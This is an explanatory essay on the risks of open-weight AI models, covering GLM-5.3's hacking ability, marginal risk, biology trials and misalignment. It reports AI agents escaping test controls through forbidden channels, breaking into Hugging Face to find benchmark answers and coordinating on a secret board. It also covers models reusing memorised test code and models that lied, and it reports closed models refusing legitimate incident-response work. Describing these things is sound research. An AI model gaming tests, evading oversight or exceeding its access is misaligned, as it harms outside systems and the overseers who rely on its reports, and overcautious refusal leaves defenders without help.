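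Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which the model has to take control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 managed this in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time. Four successes are too few to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 could do something its predecessor could not.

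Anthropic's researchers then worked with GLM-5.3 on real software. In one session, the model spent about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, finding unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into an exploit that could read a visitor's files from a malicious web page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic estimated the cost at $20.40, based on Zhipu's prices. The people supervising were professionals who could recognize a promising result, so these sessions are better evidence of how much time the models save an expert than of what a novice could do with them.

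GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. It refused a directly malicious request, but simple techniques bypassed its refusals 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against the safeguarded Claude models. The 100% figure came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered. Outsiders can't do that to Claude because they don't have its weights, so this part of the comparison shows the effect of publishing weights, regardless of the quality of Zhipu's safety training. An earlier CAISI report on GLM-5.2 also noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

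Other testers broadly support the findings about hacking ability. On 17 September, before Anthropic published, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date. It estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier, including models available only to vetted users, on a combination of CAISI's hacking benchmarks.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each requiring several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but far below the best result for any model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports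 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical test.

Irregular also found a reason for caution about such scores. GLM-5.3 had used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined from a test of whether it could spot flaws planted in open-source code. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already worked out. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the effect need not favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview, but it could make both look better at discovery than they are. Remembered code does not explain the previously unknown browser flaws that GLM-5.3 found for Anthropic.

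The open model GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the April frontier, but a newer closed model, Claude Mythos 5, was already well ahead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports ExploitBench scores of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected customers in June, two months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

### How far to trust the alarm

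Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that open-weight models are dangerous. It sells closed models, and it was considering a stock market listing when it published its tests, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. Zhipu competes with it directly. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported in June that the suspension of Fable 5 had given Zhipu an opportunity abroad.

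Anthropic's commercial interest matters less for the test scores, because CAISI, which sells no models, reached a similar conclusion, although it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI. The interest matters more for Anthropic's statement that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Laboratory benchmarks cannot establish that, because it depends on what those people could already do and whether they use the model.

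Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and supports open models, titled his October reply *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, he called it exceptional and a step towards "the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", in a post that traeai quotes. He disagrees with Anthropic because restricting open weights makes less sense if these capabilities will spread anyway.

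Lambert had already criticised the alarm over open weights that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview. 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises two of his objections. He argued that critics of open weights treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and that they assumed anyone who downloaded the weights could match the model's performance in practice, even without the necessary compute and tools.

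The gap has changed, but in hacking it has become shorter, which is not reassuring. The objection about compute is stronger. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, the entire memory of four H100s, so running it requires at least five. At $25,000 each, five would cost $125,000, not including the servers. Most amateur hackers could not afford that, but a ransomware gang could, and it could also rent the chips for a few days. Attackers without the money could pay Zhipu to run the model, but Zhipu could then see their requests. The cost of compute therefore leaves some supervision over poorer attackers but very little over rich ones.

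Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a real attack to GLM-5.3 by the end of October, two months after Zhipu published the weights. The Straits Times' article of 29 October was still about controlled tests. This could be because the model made little difference to criminals, but we would expect the same if they were using it successfully. Investigators usually find the attacker's tools, not the model that helped write them, and the developer has no records of how a private copy is used. Two months is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, and for investigators to discover it and trace the model.

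### The unilateralist's curse

Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu instead tested GLM-5.3 with selected partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone. That single release made the other companies' restrictions irrelevant for that level of hacking ability.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everybody, but each judges the action's value with some error. If each acts on their own judgment, the action happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it worthwhile, so the group acts too often even if every member is careful. Auctions have a similar problem, because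 the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose a model is too dangerous to publish, and each developer that has such a model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. With three developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 20, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Nobody has measured the 5%, which only illustrates how fast the danger grows with the number of developers.

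The calculation assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers use many of the same benchmarks, so they all miss a danger that those benchmarks don't detect. If every developer always made the same judgment, the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many there were. If they shared a judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 10% with three developers and 35% with 20. Shared evidence weakens the curse considerably but does not remove it.

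Developers also see what others decide. Zhipu knew that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, and could have taken this as evidence that publishing was unwise or that customers wanted an alternative. A developer might also think its own release matters less once someone else has published something similar, which would make later releases more likely but would not affect the first.

The assumption that all developers are equally likely to err matters at least as much. If 19 of 20 developers would never publish the dangerous model and the twentieth always would, the average chance is still 5%, but publication is certain. For any given average, differences between developers raise the chance that somebody publishes. In practice, some companies publish weights as a matter of strategy and others hardly ever do. Adding a cautious developer therefore does little harm, and persuading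 the least cautious one does more good than persuading several of the others.

The chance of a mistake also grows as developers make more decisions about releasing weights. If three developers each make four such decisions a year, and each decision independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake that year is 46%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone, for instance by deferring to what most of the group thinks. With three developers, requiring two to agree would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 14% to 0.7%, again assuming independence. But the rule would also make it more likely that a safe and useful model stays closed. If each developer had a 50% chance of wrongly withholding such a model, the chance that it stayed closed would be 13% if each could decide alone and 50% under the rule.

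The curse therefore shows that a harmful release becomes more likely as more developers can make it, but not which releases are harmful. Anthropic's tests do not show that Zhipu made a mistake in August. Whether it did depends on how much GLM-5.3 adds to what attackers could already do, and on whether defenders gain as much from it.

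## Marginal risk and the balance between attack and defence

Whether Zhipu was wrong to publish GLM-5.3 depends first on what attackers could have done without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this the central question about releasing weights. It defines marginal risk as the amount by which open-weight models increase deliberate harm beyond what closed models, or older technology such as search engines, already make possible. If hundreds of websites already explain how to pick a lock, a model that explains it too adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary, even if its answer looks alarming.

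According to the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), experts broadly agreed that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, but agreed much less about how large that risk was. Casper and colleagues (2026) still thought it unclear how much harm open-weight models would add to that caused by closed ones.

### The six steps of the test

Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an open-weight model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords. Kapoor and colleagues would have an analyst go through six steps:

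1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A lone fraudster and a spy agency would use the model differently.
2. Establish how much of the harm happens already. Phishing was common long before chatbots.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given the first three steps. Email filters work on a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, so better prose may add little.
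5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. They might use the same models to build better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show on its own that open models had made things worse, but did not claim that the studies were wrong.

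Some of the people who devised the test worked for Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla or the Open Source Initiative, which all publish or promote open models, and the test favours the open side in one respect. Step 4 depends on evidence, and when nobody has any, readers can easily mistake "no evidence of added risk" for "no added risk". *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier brief by much the same group, called the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited". That was accurate, but the evidence would also have been limited if the risk were large but poorly studied. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their test does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

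The result also depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds a lot to what an attacker could do with a search engine. It adds less to what he could do with a closed model whose safeguards he knows how to bypass, and perhaps nothing to what he could do with a similar model that another company publishes a month later. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, relies on the last of these, arguing that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would fill the gap, and some of them would be more dangerous. That may well be true, but every developer can say the same about its competitors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because analysts struggle to agree on a baseline.

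### How small steps add up

The main objection to the test is that large risks can build up through releases that each add little. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 people who attempt some kind of attack would succeed with today's tools, each new open-weight model raises that number by 15% over the previous one, and developers may publish any model that raises it by less than 20%.

| After release | Successful attackers per 1,000 | Added by the latest release |
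|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 5.3 |

Every release passes the test, yet after ten releases four times as many attackers succeed. At four releases a year, that would take two and a half years. The tenth model adds more than three times as many successful attackers as the first, but it still passes the same test because the baseline has risen.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study OpenAI used to justify releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They reason that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump in risk from any single one.

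Defenders could slow the build-up. If better defences cut the success rate by 10% after each release, only about 14 attackers in 1,000 would succeed after the tenth. To keep the number at 10, defences would have to cut the rate by 13% each time. Whether defenders can do that depends on the offence–defence balance, which probably differs between kinds of attack.

A developer considering the fifth release could reply that refusing to publish would prevent 2.6 successful attackers per 1,000, not 10, and only until somebody else published a similar model. For a single developer this is correct. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one decision changes, but it is a bad guide to how much total risk to accept, for which a fixed limit is better. Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI adopted such limits in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published some months after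 GLM-5.3. Under the framework, developers of open-weight models would act at lower levels of dangerous ability than developers of closed ones, because open-weight developers cannot add safeguards later. But a fixed limit restrains total risk only if every developer near the frontier observes it.

### Biological weapons

A small increase in risk would matter most in biology, where one successful attack could kill millions of people. Frightening demonstrations in this field are easy to produce but hard to interpret. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting round the safeguards of an open-weight Kimi model, which then produced plans for a biological attack and instructions for making nerve agents. This is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but not of marginal risk without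 a comparison with what the same researcher could have found online and a check that the instructions would work.

OpenAI tried to make that kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. For biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

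Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on chips, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none of them. Then they trained it to search the web and to answer questions about biology, including spotting deliberate errors in laboratory instructions. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

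The training helped a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it beat o3 by one point on that test. It remained well short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory instructions. It was generally stronger than other open-weight models, and on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio it scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 model with web access. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them, and OpenAI published the weights.

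The two comparisons err in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent a closed model that an attacker had tricked into complying. Nobody outside OpenAI had that version, so the comparison probably overstates what attackers could already do and makes the release look safer. They did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, as a real attacker could have, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Most of the benchmarks were harmless stand-ins for the real task, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Still, few developers have tested an open-weight model this thoroughly before releasing it, and testing the altered model was an important improvement, since an attacker would alter it too.

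The result quickly became dated. In July 2025 OpenAI had already treated another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. If open-weight models follow closed ones by three to eight months, some probably reached similar general ability by the spring of 2026, though the lag in biology may differ from the average. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

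### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether AI models enable novices to do laboratory work they could not do otherwise, a question benchmarks cannot settle. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

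For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| | With AI and internet | With internet only |
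|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells, and about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the individual steps, which suggests that AI helped somewhat. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

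The trial does not prove that AI is no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. A trial like this could not realistically detect increments as small as those in the table of ten releases. By the usual formula, it would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect a 15% relative improvement on a success rate of 6.6%.

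The trial might also overstate the danger, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But it might understate the danger too, because they studied novices with a four-hour lesson in using AI, not trained biologists, and used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial compared AI with the internet, not open-weight models with closed ones. Still, if the closed models of 2025 gave novices little help, open-weight models of the same quality can hardly have added much. This is probably the trial's best contribution to the debate over release.

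Some trained biologists have used closed models for work that could support biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude this way. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* notes that Anthropic did not claim the scientists meant harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

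*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can serve vaccines as well as weapons. Claude's filter blocked the request, which had come through a platform that disguised users' locations. The platform then passed prompts that Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards, which is very relevant to marginal risk. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

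So closed models are a useful but imperfect barrier. Anthropic noticed these people because it could see their requests, and in another case, on bird flu, its filters restricted a researcher to weaker models. But a refusal protects the public only if the next model the user tries also refuses or is much worse. Every capable model without safeguards makes other developers' safeguards less effective, whether its developer publishes the weights or runs a careless service.

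### Cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully, and defenders could use the same models. As step 6 of their framework requires, they listed their assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

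OpenAI's tests a year later were consistent with that judgment. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but it barely improved. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps, every model they tested failed every time unless it received hints. By the autumn of 2026, however, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was writing browser exploits nearly as often as the model that Anthropic had withheld in April. Kapoor and colleagues' judgment may have been right in 2024, but it cannot settle the matter now. Some of the assumptions still hold, since vetted defenders have access to closed models that are better than GLM-5.3. Smaller organisations without such access may be more exposed.

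Attackers have misused closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers split the work into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic closed their accounts after discovering the campaign.

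This case weakens the argument for closed models because the hackers got past the safeguards, so the right baseline for an open-weight release is a world in which people already do some harm with closed models. It also strengthens the argument, because Anthropic noticed the hackers and stopped them. Open-weight models were available in 2025 and would have left no record with a developer, so the hackers presumably found Claude enough of an improvement to accept the risk of discovery. If open-weight models come close enough to the best closed ones, a similar group may use those instead, and Anthropic would not be able to detect the attack.

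### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images that people make of others without their consent, finding that open models pose considerable marginal risk and that there is no easy defence. People had already long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. But users of open-weight image models can fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with people who have no technical skill. The models run on a laptop or even a phone, so the cost of compute, which prevents most amateurs from running GLM-5.3, is not an obstacle.

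Later research supports this. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Nobody knows how many images users made with them, and not all of the images will have been sexual, but the scale is far beyond the Telegram account's.

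Closed weights did not prevent the same harm when the developer's safeguards were weak. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Some of the people shown may have consented. xAI restricted the feature after several governments protested.

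Because Grok is a closed model, xAI could change it for all its users at once, but nobody can do that to 35,000 downloadable variants of open models. Civitai, a website where users had shared many of these variants, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The ban made new copies harder to find, but the old ones kept working. Kapoor and colleagues had suggested this kind of pressure on distribution, and they also mention Stop NCII, an organisation that helps victims get known images taken down across several platforms. These measures can reduce the harm, but victims have to rely on them after the event.

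### Which side gains more

Marginal risk measures what attackers gain, while the offence–defence balance also includes what defenders gain. A capability that is very useful to attackers can therefore still make people safer overall if it is even more useful to defenders.

In software, there are sound arguments for both attackers and defenders having the advantage. Defenders have to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Zhang adds that defenders of important systems cannot yet trust unreliable AI tools with them, while an attacker loses little if a tool fails. He also cites a poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems, can search them for flaws before anyone attacks, and can use several layers of protection. A software company can also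 fix a flaw for everyone who installs the update.

Whether a model helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who uses it first. Suppose a model can find 20 flaws in a hospital's record system. If the supplier runs the model first and the hospital installs fixes for 19 of them, an attacker with the same model has one flaw left to find instead of 20. Publishing the weights gives both sides the model on the same day, but the supplier may need a week to write a fix and the hospital another month to install it. This is why some people propose giving defenders a head start. Defenders can still gain the advantage over the years as they work through the backlog of old flaws and use the model to check new software before selling it.

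### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known case in this debate began inside OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well several of its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet by communicating through channels they were not allowed to use and exploiting flaws in OpenAI's shared infrastructure. They then broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

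The agents were trying to do well in the ExploitGym test. Fortune (2026) reports that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research studied how the agents collaborated on the attack through a secret messaging board. OpenAI asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covers a longer period and is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The behaviour emerged in May, according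 to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when its staff, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

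Hugging Face's defenders had to analyse logs full of real attack commands and malicious code. The closed models they tried first, which CBS News identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, refused to help because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The defenders then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

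Both camps have used the story. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, emphasises the irony that a Chinese model helped an American company recover from an incident involving an American one. David Sacks wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Taken literally, this is an argument for loosening the safeguards on closed models, not for publishing their weights.

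The attack is strong evidence that a leading closed developer can lose control of its own models, and that keeping weights secret does not contain a model's actions. It is weak evidence about what ordinary customers can do with closed models, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. The defence shows that an open-weight model was a practical way round safeguards that misfired, but GLM-5.2 helped only after the break-in. Hugging Face also has servers and some of the world's best-qualified staff for running such a model, and a hospital would have struggled to do the same.

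The case also does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals helped the defenders, but it could have helped a criminal too. We would need to know how often each side benefits in this way to judge the balance, and defenders are much more likely than criminals to publish what they did.

### Why biology may be different

In the same month, more than 70 companies signed the open letter in favour of open weights. They argued that attackers would use advanced AI, so defenders needed comparable models, and that open ones "broaden defensive capability". Amodei replied, in the statement Anthropic published, that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He said a sufficiently capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best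 case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

The defensive half of this argument is convincing. A software company can send a fix to a million computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, and AI speeds up only some of those steps. Delay is also much more harmful. If an outbreak doubled every five days unchecked, one case would become about a million in 100 days, so even a remarkably fast vaccine would arrive late.

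Governments can prepare some defences before a particular virus emerges, because these defences work against many threats. For example, governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation, monitor sewage for new diseases and require companies that make DNA to check their orders. AI may help with some of these measures. However, they take years to put in place, so they help only if governments start before the dangerous models appear.

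The offensive half is much less certain. It requires that a model can enable someone to make such a weapon who otherwise could not. Novices in 2025 got little measurable help, and OpenAI's altered model was worse than experts at the troubleshooting that laboratory work depends on. Neither result covers trained biologists or current models, so Amodei could still be right about the near future. If he is, the marginal risk of a release could be unacceptable even if the added probability of an attack is small, because the harm would be so large and nobody could take the weights back.

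Amodei does not claim to have proved his case, and wants testing before release to decide it. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as the AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that Zhang quotes. They also measure only the attacking side of the balance. A laboratory trial could show how much a new model helps someone make a virus, but not how long a country would take to vaccinate its population against it.

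## Misalignment and the number of developers

Unlike the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, misalignment can cause harm that nobody intends, so it is a separate reason to worry about spreading AI widely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, though nobody at the company wanted them to. Vetting customers would not have stopped them, because no customer was involved.

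The larger fear concerns more capable systems that can plan far ahead. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual argument that a capable system with the wrong aim would have a reason to acquire power and resources, which are useful for almost any aim, and to stop people from interfering. A careful developer with good intentions could therefore cause a catastrophe through a mistake in training. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. More optimistic and more pessimistic values for his premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he has since raised his estimate above 10%.

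People who conclude that only a few organisations should develop advanced AI, and that they should keep it closed, usually rely on three premises:

- Every additional developer adds a chance that somebody builds a misaligned system.
- Nobody can withdraw a misaligned model once its weights are public.
- If the danger grows, developers will have to slow down together, and only a few can agree to do that.

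### More developers, more chances to fail

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, defended the premise that more developers mean more risk of misalignment in the comments on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. He compares building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. If each project has a 5% chance of drawing a misaligned system, five projects have a 23% chance of drawing at least one. He thinks one bad draw could be catastrophic even if all the others are good, because destroying is easier than protecting.

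Scher's problem differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which several developers judge the same model and the most optimistic one publishes it. His problem would remain even if all the developers agreed about the risks and kept their weights secret, because each would still build its own system. Strictly speaking, though, each draw is a model, not a company, so a single fast developer can draw as often as several slow ones. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June.

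Competition may also make each developer's attempt riskier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several companies each choose how much care to take, and care slows them down. How much safety a company gives up depends on how badly it wants to win. A company that is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself has no reason to hurry, because it gains only by making a disaster less likely. A company that regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster can gain by cutting safety to improve its chances of winning, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

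The economist Li Gan modelled a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three companies compete while AI takes over AI research. Each gains by finishing early and counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin them all. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint gains, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. Adding companies raises the total risk in the cases Gan calibrated.

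Gan calls these numbers a scenario. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the companies in his model raced that fast. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race that hard. It also assumes that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research were less productive, a delay would reduce the danger much less.

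Hadshar replied to Scher that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. Davidson suggested that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safer. It could find an alignment method that works for larger systems and share it, or it could produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to systems that seek power, which would force the others to take the problem seriously. Scher thought this plausible but unlikely, because companies keep commercially valuable research from their rivals.

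Having several developers may also avoid a single shared failure. If one model ran a country's hospitals, banks and power stations, one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once. This is a good argument for having several developers but a poor one for publishing weights, because wide use of one open-weight model can reduce variety. The many models people have made by modifying Alibaba's Qwen, for example, may well share its flaws.

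### Withdrawing a misaligned model

A developer cannot switch off copies of its model that other people run, but honest users, unlike criminals, usually want a fix. A hospital whose scheduling assistant wrongly removes patients from the waiting list will want to replace it. Recalls should therefore work better against misalignment than against misuse, as long as users hear about the fault and act on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists loss of control as an unacceptable outcome and warns that nobody can guarantee that users will adopt a fix. *MAIAM* notes that someone can build a copy into an autonomous agent without the developer's knowledge, so the developer may not know whom to warn.

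Users may also notice a fault and not mind it. In 2025 Scher remarked that many customers, including him, had switched to newer models because they were more capable, even though they lied blatantly. The developers could have withdrawn these closed models but had a commercial reason to keep selling them. A system that hid its aims until it could act on them would be worse, because neither its users nor its developer would see a reason to withdraw it.

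A stray copy also needs hardware before it can do much. Kimi K3 fills the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost about $875,000. Scientific American reported that demand for the model exceeded even Moonshot's own computing capacity, and that the company stopped accepting subscriptions three days after announcing the model. A misaligned copy would have to rent or steal its chips and keep their owners from noticing. A smaller model needs fewer chips. GLM-5.3 can run on five H100s, and it is good at hacking, which a misaligned copy could use to get more.

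One commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* thought it was already too late to ban models like Llama 3, and that the only workable rule was a red line at full autonomous replication, where a model can copy itself to new machines, pay for them and adapt without human help. The commenter believed, but could not show, that this would still leave people enough time before a takeover.

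The compute argument suggests that loss of control is most dangerous inside the closed laboratories, which have the most capable systems and many chips. The best-documented escape of 2026 also happened in one. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that nobody knows how to align AI, so the big companies don't have it under control in a way that hobbyists with open weights could ruin. It adds that even if the companies learned to align AI, their lead of about six months would limit the threat of a takeover by open-weight models.

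These are good reasons not to treat closed weights as a solution to misalignment, but they are less reassuring about open weights. If open-weight models are three to eight months behind, then by spring 2027 they may be able to do what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Many more organisations, some with no security staff, could then repeat OpenAI's mistake. We are also more likely to hear about escapes from closed laboratories, because their developers keep records and reporters watch them closely.

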